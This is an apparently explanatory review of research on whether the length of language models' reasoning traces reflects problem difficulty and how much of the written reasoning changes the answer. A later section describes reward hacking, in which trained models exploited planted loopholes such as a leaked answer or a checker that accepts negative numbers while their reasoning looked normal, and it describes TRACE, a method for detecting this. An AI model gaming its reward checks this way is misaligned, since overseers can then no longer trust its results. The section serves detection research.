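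The last row of the table casts doubt on the view that training for reasoning produces the alignment. DeepSeek-V3 wrote step-by-step text only because the prompt asked for it, and the difference between its result and DeepSeek-R1's could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). A test on 160 items may be too small to detect a real difference of this size, but some of the correlation seems to appear whenever a model writes step by step.

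Arthur also shows that the length of a single trace is noisy. The correlations in the table come from one run per item, with the model always picking the most likely next token. When Arthur instead sampled tokens from GPT-OSS-20B and averaged the length over 25 runs, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and DeepSeek-R1's rose by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. People's times are averages over about 30 participants per item, so it is fair to average the model's lengths too. Correlations from single runs, including some of those in the original debate, may therefore understate how well average length tracks difficulty, though they give a more realistic idea of how well the length of one trace does.

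A choice can also be difficult because the options are close, even when there is no correct answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, had people and three frontier models judge pairs of social media posts whose features varied from pair to pair. The models' reasoning effort predicted how long people took to decide. Both people and models spent more effort when the most important features were the same in both posts. When both posts contained identical offensive language, summaries of the models' reasoning more often covered secondary matters such as replies and engagement. The reasoning is longer in these cases because the models go through more considerations when the main one doesn't settle the choice.

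Experiments with invented words gave a different result. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two Italian experiments in which people chose which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. The first paired a real target word with invented options, and the second did the reverse. DeepSeek-R1's token counts had no significant relation to human response times in either experiment. For OpenAI's o4-mini, one of four correlations was significant, at 0.28. One result that only just passes the significance threshold is not surprising across eight tests.

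Each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true value were 0.2 or 0.3, as it was for several models on the abductive task, 50 items would often be too few to detect it, so the lack of a significant correlation is not strong evidence that no relation exists. Still, it is plausible that length doesn't track difficulty here, because models and people may use different cues and so have little reason to find the same items hard. People judge an invented word by its sound and spelling, and notice fragments that resemble familiar words. A model receives the word as tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which isolates an Italian cue to meaning. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance.

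Even where length follows the human order, people and models may differ in when they stop. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. Successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, partly because many people gave up after a few changes to the grid. For models, failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. The published data contain only one attempt per model and puzzle, so the 26% figure compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model. Still, a long trace on an ARC puzzle may come from a hard puzzle or from a model that has gone wrong, and the token count alone doesn't distinguish the two.

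### Problems with a known number of steps

Human response time is an indirect measure of difficulty, because people read at different speeds, get bored, and know some things that models don't. With an artificial problem, researchers can calculate how much work a solution takes and compare the length of the model's reasoning trace with that amount.

Researchers testing whether longer reasoning tracks harder problems must decide which kind of work to count. *Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) describes tasks as finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. This separates the number of states in the machine from the number of moves a given input needs, much as the number of streets in a town differs from the number of turns on a route through it.

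For each task, Lee and colleagues looked for the reasoning length at which a model was most likely to answer correctly. This length was greater for problems that required more moves, but the number of states made no difference, which surprised the researchers. Both results fit the argument about sequential steps, because each move depends on the one before, while additional states only give the model more to look up. The researchers also improved accuracy by predicting the best length for new problems and discarding answers of other lengths. A model whose reasoning length isn't controlled may still write much more than the best length.

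*Performative Thinking?* by Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) is the most direct test of whether reasoning gets longer when a problem requires more work. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the path and a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next. At each step it takes the square that seems to lie on the shortest route, judging by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and adds that square's neighbours to the list. The trace records these operations one by one, so its length measures exactly how much searching the maze required. A model that had learned the algorithm would write traces of the same length as those of A*.

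Palod and colleagues then gave the models grids with no walls. These are the easiest possible problems, since the path runs straight to the goal, but they look nothing like the mazes in the training data. The models often wrote far too much and sometimes never reached a solution. On other types of maze that were absent from training, the length of the model's trace was only loosely related to that of the true A* trace. When the two were related, the mazes resembled the training data. Palod and colleagues conclude that the models were approximately recalling traces from training, and that trace length depended more on how much a maze differed from the training data than on how much work it needed.

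The empty grids are valuable evidence because they separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. In most sets of problems, the hard ones are also the unusual ones, so either property could explain a long trace. Empty grids are easy but unusual, and their traces were long.

It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models. The maze models were small, were trained only on mazes, and learned only by imitating traces. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on an enormous range of text before reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, and many fewer problems are unfamiliar to it. A small network may also break down on problems outside its training data, in which case the length of its output would be weak evidence about its reasoning. The experiment shows that a model's traces can look like adaptive search, and match the length of such a search on familiar problems, without the model adapting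 to the problem, but it doesn't show that this is true of R1.

### Puzzles near the point of failure

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, suggests that a model's reasoning traces don't keep getting longer as problems approach and pass the limit of what it can solve. The study tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. A simulator checked each move and recorded where a solution first went wrong.

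The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, conventional models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, with fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to near zero.

At first, the reasoning models' traces grew with the size of the puzzle. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the traces began to shrink, although the models were well short of the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a limit in how these models scale their reasoning. The relation between length and difficulty can therefore reverse, so a moderately short trace might come from a puzzle within the model's ability or from one far beyond it.

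Critics raised several objections, which affect the accuracy and length results differently. Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known response, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus, partly as a joke, and later acknowledged mistakes in it. Its main objection was that models had to list every move, so large Tower of Hanoi puzzles tested how much text a model could or would output. The models sometimes wrote that they were stopping the list to keep it short.

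If writing each move takes 10 tokens, an eight-disk puzzle needs 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, far below the 64,000-token limit. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. The limit therefore prevents full solutions to the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the models started to fail on smaller ones. However, a model may stop well before the limit because the full list of moves would be very long. This would shorten the trace even if the model had not reached a barrier in its reasoning.

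The collapse in accuracy may also be less abrupt than it appears, because a solution counts as correct only if every move is correct. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will solve 53% of puzzles with six disks (63 moves) but only 8% of those with eight (255 moves), even though the individual moves are no harder.

Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat are impossible under the rules, yet the study counted the models' failures on them as errors. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi experiments. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when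 they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. So output limits don't explain all the failures, and the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Changing the form of the answer can greatly reduce the token count. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. A program for 15 disks is no longer than one for five, so the token count no longer depends on the number of moves. Later in 2025, researchers at Cognizant instead had GPT-4.1-mini, a conventional model, produce every move for 20 disks. It completed more than a million moves without an error. The researchers used separate calls to the model for each move and had several calls vote on it.

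The difficulty at which models fail therefore depends on the model, the form of the answer and the tools available. Current models can often write and run code, which makes even a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle fairly easy for them. The shrinking traces were observed in models from early 2025 that had to write out every move. Still, they show that length need not rise with difficulty, and the relation is most likely to fail near the limit of what a model can do.

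### Difficulty and familiarity

Vankov and colleagues and Palod and colleagues give similar explanations for why length sometimes tracks difficulty: the model was trained on long solutions to hard problems and imitates them. Hu and Wang report a finding from earlier work by Hu's group that counts against this as a complete explanation. That work examined distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate the traces of a stronger teacher. The teachers, trained by reinforcement learning, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the students. If copying long solutions to hard problems were all that mattered, the students should have done about as well, since they were trained to copy. Reinforcement learning seems to add something, perhaps because it rewards correct answers, so a model benefits from writing more only when that helps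 it reach them. The students may also have been weaker models in general, which could account for part of the gap.

The student models and the maze models both learned by imitation, and in both, the link between length and difficulty was weaker when they could not rely on imitation. Palod and colleagues' result therefore probably applies better to distilled models, including many of the small open models that researchers study, than to the large models trained by reinforcement learning.

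An experimenter could test how much familiarity matters in the large models by keeping the number of steps fixed and changing only how strange the problem looks, for example by putting the Tower of Hanoi into a story about something else and renaming every object. If the disguise made traces much longer, length would be tracking familiarity. But the disguised problem would also be harder in one sense, because recognising a familiar problem is part of solving it, for people as well as for models. The empty grids avoid this ambiguity because there is so little in them to recognise.

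Current evidence suggests that reasoning length is a reasonable sign of difficulty when one model, at one effort setting, works on problems that resemble its training data and that it can mostly solve. Length is more reliable for ranking many problems than for judging a single one, and more reliable when averaged over several runs. On unfamiliar problems, a long trace may mean only that the model has not seen anything similar. On problems beyond the model's ability, the trace can continue without progress, as it did for the models that failed on ARC puzzles, or end early, as it did on the Tower of Hanoi.

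## How much of the written reasoning changes the answer

A trace can get longer on harder problems even if most of its text has no effect on the answer. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B did nearly as well without a trace on five of six tasks, but they tested each trace only as a whole. To find out which parts change the answer, researchers stop a model partway through its trace and check what it would answer at that point.

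### Reading an answer early

One way to test how much of the written reasoning changes the answer is to make the model answer early. The experimenter takes a finished trace, keeps only the first few sentences, and adds the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the phrase, and the experimenter records the answer and the probability the model gave it. Repeating this with one more sentence each time shows how the answer and its probability change as the model sees more of the reasoning.

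Suppose someone buys four pens at £3 each and six notebooks at £5 each, pays with a £50 note, and asks a model for the change. Here is a ten-sentence trace, with invented probabilities for the correct forced answer, £8:

| Sentences kept | Last sentence kept | Probability of £8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (none) | 0.05 |
| 1 | Restates the question | 0.05 |
| 2 | Plans to price the pens and notebooks separately | 0.06 |
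| 3 | The pens cost £12 | 0.20 |
| 4 | The notebooks cost £30 | 0.54 |
| 5 | Rereads the question to check the quantities | 0.54 |
| 6 | The total is £42, which leaves £8 | 0.96 |
| 7 | Adds 12 and 30 again | 0.97 |
| 8 | Wonders whether there is a discount | 0.96 |
| 9 | Subtracts each item from £50 and gets £8 again | 0.98 |
| 10 | Expresses confidence in the result | 0.98 |

Sentences 3, 4 and 6 account for 0.90 of the total rise of 0.93 in probability. The last four sentences have almost no effect on the answer but still add to the token count. Sentence 2 also hardly raises the probability, but the plan it contains may be the reason the model wrote sentences 3 and 4. Forcing an answer partway through tests whether the text so far is enough to reach it, but doesn't test whether earlier sentences led the model to write later ones. The number of large jumps is therefore a minimum for the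 number of steps that mattered.

Researchers can also train a probe on many finished traces to predict the final answer from the hidden states in the first part of a trace. They can then apply it at every position in a new trace without interrupting the model. This is easiest with multiple-choice questions, where the probe chooses among only a few letters.

The two tests can give different results. Forcing an answer gives the model a few extra forward passes, in which it may work out something new. A probe may pick up information the model would not have used. Both tests compare positions in the text, unlike the logit lens, which compares layers at a single position.

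### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A simple probe on one token's hidden state did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. For comparison, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial trace and report whether the text had reached an answer. They call reasoning performative when the probe can identify the final answer long before a reader of the text can, because the model is then writing as though the question were still open.

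The results depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose along the trace, with a score of 0 meaning that they rose at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller difference, so on the hard GPQA Diamond questions its text matched its internal state less closely than R1's did.

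On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident in R1's eventual answer before the model had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. The probe was less able to predict smaller models' answers early on. For the smallest R1 variant, with 1.5 billion weights, it started near chance on MMLU and could predict the answer mainly in the second half of the trace.

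Phrases such as "wait" may be only weak evidence that a model is still deciding. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, yet those traces still contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This roughly twofold difference is a weaker pattern than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. The researchers also found no consistent link between when these phrases appeared and when the probe's output changed.

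For R1, stopping as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning traces from three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They kept only traces in which reasoning helped, meaning the model was wrong without a trace and became much more confident with one.

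The models usually settled on an answer suddenly. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, compared with only about 1.2 times in the shopping example. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

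Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the position of the boundary more than task difficulty does, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues probably found the earliest answers on those questions.

In many traces, the model was at first fairly confident in a different answer and changed it before the boundary. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer, so some of the extra length came with a change in the answer the model would have given.

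The researchers tested the text on each side of the boundary by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave its original answer in 95% of runs. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

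The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers discarded everything after the earlier text when they altered it, so the model had no chance to catch the errors in a later check.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary as the model writes. The abstract reports savings of up to 55% of the trace with negligible loss, while the conclusion gives 35%. The savings vary by model, and the loss of accuracy is small only with cautious settings or on suitable tasks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97%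 to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

### The first correct answer and the smallest sufficient budget

A simpler method uses only the text. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, divide the number of the first step that contains the correct answer by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the answer first appears in the last step. In tests of three small models on MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses continued after the answer had appeared. In one case, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. The stronger models did little better than the weakest. *TRACES* (2026) reports that in correct traces the answer first appears, on average, within the first 33% of the steps. After that, models spend less of the trace restating the problem and recalling definitions.

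These figures rely on hindsight, because they come only from responses that ended correctly, and identifying the first correct step requires an answer key. A model that has written 12, then 15, then 18 as possible answers may not yet have a good reason to prefer 18, even if 18 is correct.

Huang and colleagues looked for shorter traces that the same model could have written. They had a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights extend four candidate traces at once and keep those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the average trace shrank from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. But total computation probably rose, because the model extended four candidates to find one short trace.

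The researchers then trained models partly on traces found by a related search. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that this cut Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2025 from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens without loss of accuracy. So the model did not need its original response length to reach that accuracy. But the trained model may solve the problems in a different way, so the result doesn't show that half the tokens in any particular original trace had no effect on the answer.

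In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) cut off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 at fixed budgets of 256 to 4,096 tokens. On both grade-school problems and MATH-500, 256 tokens was enough for the model to reach 95% of its accuracy without a budget. But for MATH-500, the confidence interval for the number of tokens needed runs from 256 to 4,096, the entire range they tested. The budget also applied only to the reasoning trace, so the model could continue calculating in its visible reply.

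On older AIME problems, which are much harder, no budget was sufficient. In 113 of 200 runs, the model finished its trace, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and was right 96.5% of the time. In the other 87, it was still writing at the 10,000-token ceiling and was right 11.5% of the time, so the longest traces mostly led to wrong answers. Oladri and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely next token, a setting that DeepSeek advises against because it can cause endless repetition. The share of unfinished traces might therefore be lower in normal use.

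### Decisions made before the reasoning

An answer may be readable even earlier, before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decide to use a tool, such as a weather service, before they start to reason about it. They trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, and report an AUC above 0.9 for each of two small reasoning models on each of two sets of requests. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

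A probe could score highly even if the model hadn't yet decided, because some requests came with no tools, and detecting this would be enough to predict the choice well. The researchers therefore also tried steering. They took the average hidden state before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added or subtracted the difference while the model ran.

At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Vectors from an unrelated decision reversed none. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music, but with steering it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

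Steering against the original choice made the average trace longer in 13 of the 16 groups compared and left it about the same length in the other three. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls and it made the call anyway, its average trace grew from 208 to 477 tokens on one set of requests.

The requests were the same, so the extra tokens can't reflect harder problems. In the cases where the model resisted, the extra tokens didn't accompany a different action either. Length here seems to measure something like hesitation, or how much the model writes when its internal leaning conflicts with the request.

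The extra reasoning might still have helped the model resist the steering, but the results without reasoning suggest otherwise. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B reversed 49% of its tool calls when it reasoned first and only 18% when it answered the same requests directly. However, the researchers applied the steering throughout generation, so longer traces received more of it. The traces may also have been longer partly because the steering constantly interfered with the text, and not only because the model was overturning an earlier decision.

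Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small conventional models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On most tasks, their probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

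Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. But on spotting anachronisms, a task where reasoning added little, a misleading trace changed more than half of each model's answers. An answer can therefore be readable at the start of the reasoning and still depend on the text that follows.

### When the answer is not available early

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had two conventional Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 grade-school word problems step by step, and forced an answer after each step. The table shows how often the answer was correct:

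| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

Accuracy after the first step was only about 4% of what the models achieved with the full solution. The contrast with R1 on MMLU could have three explanations. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time on four-option questions but almost never when the answer is a number. Each step of a word problem also tends to need the result of the previous one. Finally, these small models write short solutions with less redundant text at the end. The results do not contradict the budget study, since 256 tokens are probably enough to solve most grade-school problems in full.

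Garcia's main finding is that tests that corrupt part of a trace can mostly detect where the answer is written. When worked solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting the final third lowered the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In another experiment, the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave that wrong answer every time. The effect nearly disappeared in a model with 32 billion weights.

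Forced answers could have the same weakness. If the last sentence before the cut is "so the total is 8", the model may just copy the 8. Part of the sudden jump at the commitment boundary may come from copying the first stated answer, even if the model had already done most of the work. The models in that study were larger than those Garcia found most susceptible, but Qwen3-14B, which both studies tested, followed the wrong last line in 48% of cases.

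### Why later checks can still be useful

Even if an early answer is genuine, the model may need the rest of the trace to check it. One MMLU question given to R1 was about the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have saved tokens but produced the wrong answer.

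Checks like this can be worthwhile even if they rarely change anything. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the early answer is right 85 times. Checking spoils one of the right answers and corrects eight of the 15 wrong ones. It makes no difference in 91 runs, but accuracy rises from 85% to 92%. Whether the checks are worth the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

In the early-stopping experiments, the last 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU contributed about 3% of its accuracy. On the logic puzzles, the tokens that GPT-OSS-20B skipped were only 6% of the trace, but skipping them lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Scalena and colleagues add that text after the boundary may have uses that a forced answer can't reveal, such as improving the model's estimate of its own confidence or helping with a follow-up question.

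### Counting steps

Many of these results are reported as shares of a trace's steps, but researchers divide traces differently. Huang and colleagues start a new step at every line break, Boppana and colleagues at every blank line, and Scalena and colleagues at the end of every sentence. If a ten-line trace has four sentences in each of its first five lines and one in each of its last five, an answer at the end of the fifth line comes halfway through the lines but 80% of the way through the sentences. A model that writes short paragraphs would also have more steps than one that writes long ones, even if both did the same work. This makes step counts, like token counts, hard to compare across models.

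Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tried to divide traces by meaning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph whose nodes are steps, and mark the nodes in attempts that the reasoning model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the fraction of nodes marked as abandoned. A correct step still counts as failed if it belongs to an abandoned attempt.

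Feng and colleagues collected 16 attempts per question from ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, and compared only attempts at the same question. Attempts with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models on both sets of questions. Length predicted correctness less consistently. On AIME 2025, choosing the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction from 64 attempts raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. This result shows only that the fraction predicts correctness, although Feng and colleagues present it as causal evidence.

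Their editing experiment is closer to a causal test. They took wrong traces from R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, cut them off at the end of an abandoned branch, and had the model continue with or without that branch. R1 reached the right answer in 24% of continuations without the branch and 10% with it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 27% and 17%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped almost as much as removing it.

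Abandoned steps can therefore change the answer for the worse. The size of the effect may not be typical, because the researchers edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. In a successful trace, a failed attempt may have led the model to the right method.

### TRACE: effort as the share of the trace a model needs

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use the forced answer to measure effort. They want to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets its training reward through a loophole instead of solving the task. A hacking model may still write a long and plausible trace. They reason that exploiting the loophole takes less work than solving the task, so the model could have earned the reward after only a small part of that trace.

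The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts a trace at several percentages of its length and forces the model to answer at each cut. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and calculates the share that earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against the percentage of the trace, and a high score means low effort. The score is about 0.1 if forced answers earn the reward only in the last 10% of the trace, and 1 if they earn it from the start.

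To test this, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. To label the cheating responses, they swapped in a wrong hint or removed the loophole from the checker. They flagged a response as cheating if its score exceeded the same model's average before training.

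They compared TRACE with larger models that read the traces and looked for signs of cheating. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method catches most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. For a model trained on the leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

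With the negative-number loophole, the models often reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so a person reading the reasoning would find little sign of cheating. TRACE caught them because their answers were already negative when they were forced to answer early in their reasoning. Token counts didn't reveal the cheating, because trace length changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was known to be cheating.

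TRACE has several limits:

- It measures a share of the trace, not an amount of work. If an honest model finds the answer at token 900 of 1,000, its score is about 0.1. If it then adds 9,000 tokens of checks, the score rises to about 0.91, although it needed the same 900 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for such overthinking with questions that have no loophole.
- It works poorly on multiple-choice and similar questions, where a model can guess from the options and use the trace to justify the guess.
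- It needs a trace. One model learned to exploit a programming loophole without writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut.
- The threshold assumes that the model didn't cheat before training.
- The loopholes were simple and artificial, and real ones may take more work to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high scores during training would backfire, because a model could learn to produce the rewarded answer only at the end of a full trace. They suggest testing whether other measures of effort, including the deep-thinking ratio, can detect the same kind of cheating.

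## What changes reasoning length without changing the work

A model's reasoning traces can get longer or shorter even when the problems stay the same. Training can accidentally favour longer traces, and some models are wordier than others. How researchers pool questions or stop runs can also make length look helpful or harmful when it is neither. Researchers have to rule out these causes before treating a token count as a measure of effort.

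### Training that favours long wrong answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

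The original version averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the responses. Suppose response i in a group of G has Tᵢ tokens and an advantage of Aᵢ. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, GRPO maximises

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ rᵢₜ · Aᵢ

where rᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Each token therefore has a weight of Aᵢ/(G·Tᵢ), which shrinks as the response gets longer.

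In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If one response of each kind has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, the weights (leaving out the shared factor 1/G) are:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight of each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, short | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 10,000 | +1 | +0.0001 |
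| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −1 | −0.0001 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this trains a model towards longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

Both wrong answers get the same total penalty, but in the standard derivation of this kind of training, every token gets the full advantage of its response, whatever the length. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither the length nor the standard deviation belongs in the formula. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length.

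Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. Some of the steady growth of DeepSeek's traces during training, which many people had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning skills, may therefore be a side effect of GRPO's formula, which divides by length. Other groups had seen similar growth with PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions of PPO and found that the code in all five does divide by length.

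Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the mechanism separately, using a simpler training method. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones, as we would expect if weak penalties on long wrong answers made outputs longer.

The size and direction of the effect depend on the training run. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because correct and wrong responses roughly balance in each update, and stronger in GSPO, a later method that still has the length bias. It adds that the effect pushes responses to get shorter when accuracy during training is high and longer when it is low. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes shortening in a model that lists the objects in crowded images.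 Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so the formula pushed the model to list fewer objects.

The corrections have drawbacks too. Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another option is to sum the losses of all tokens in a batch and divide by the number of tokens. This gives every token the same weight, so a response of 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 1,000, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that long responses come to dominate the batch. Engineers have to choose between weighting tokens equally and weighting responses equally, and either choice can affect the length of the trained model's traces.

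### Longer traces on questions already solved

The division by length can't directly explain why traces also grow on questions that a model always gets right. If all responses in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's responses to questions it already solved every time at the start of training. The responses grew longer on both training and test questions.

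Words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, became more common at the same time. They increased on both easy and hard questions, but more on hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard questions, where it helps, and then does the same on easy ones. Their training used ordinary GRPO, so the length bias may have produced some of the extra text on hard questions that then spread to easy ones. The bias can't explain all of the growth, because responses also grew under supervised fine-tuning, which has no advantages to divide.

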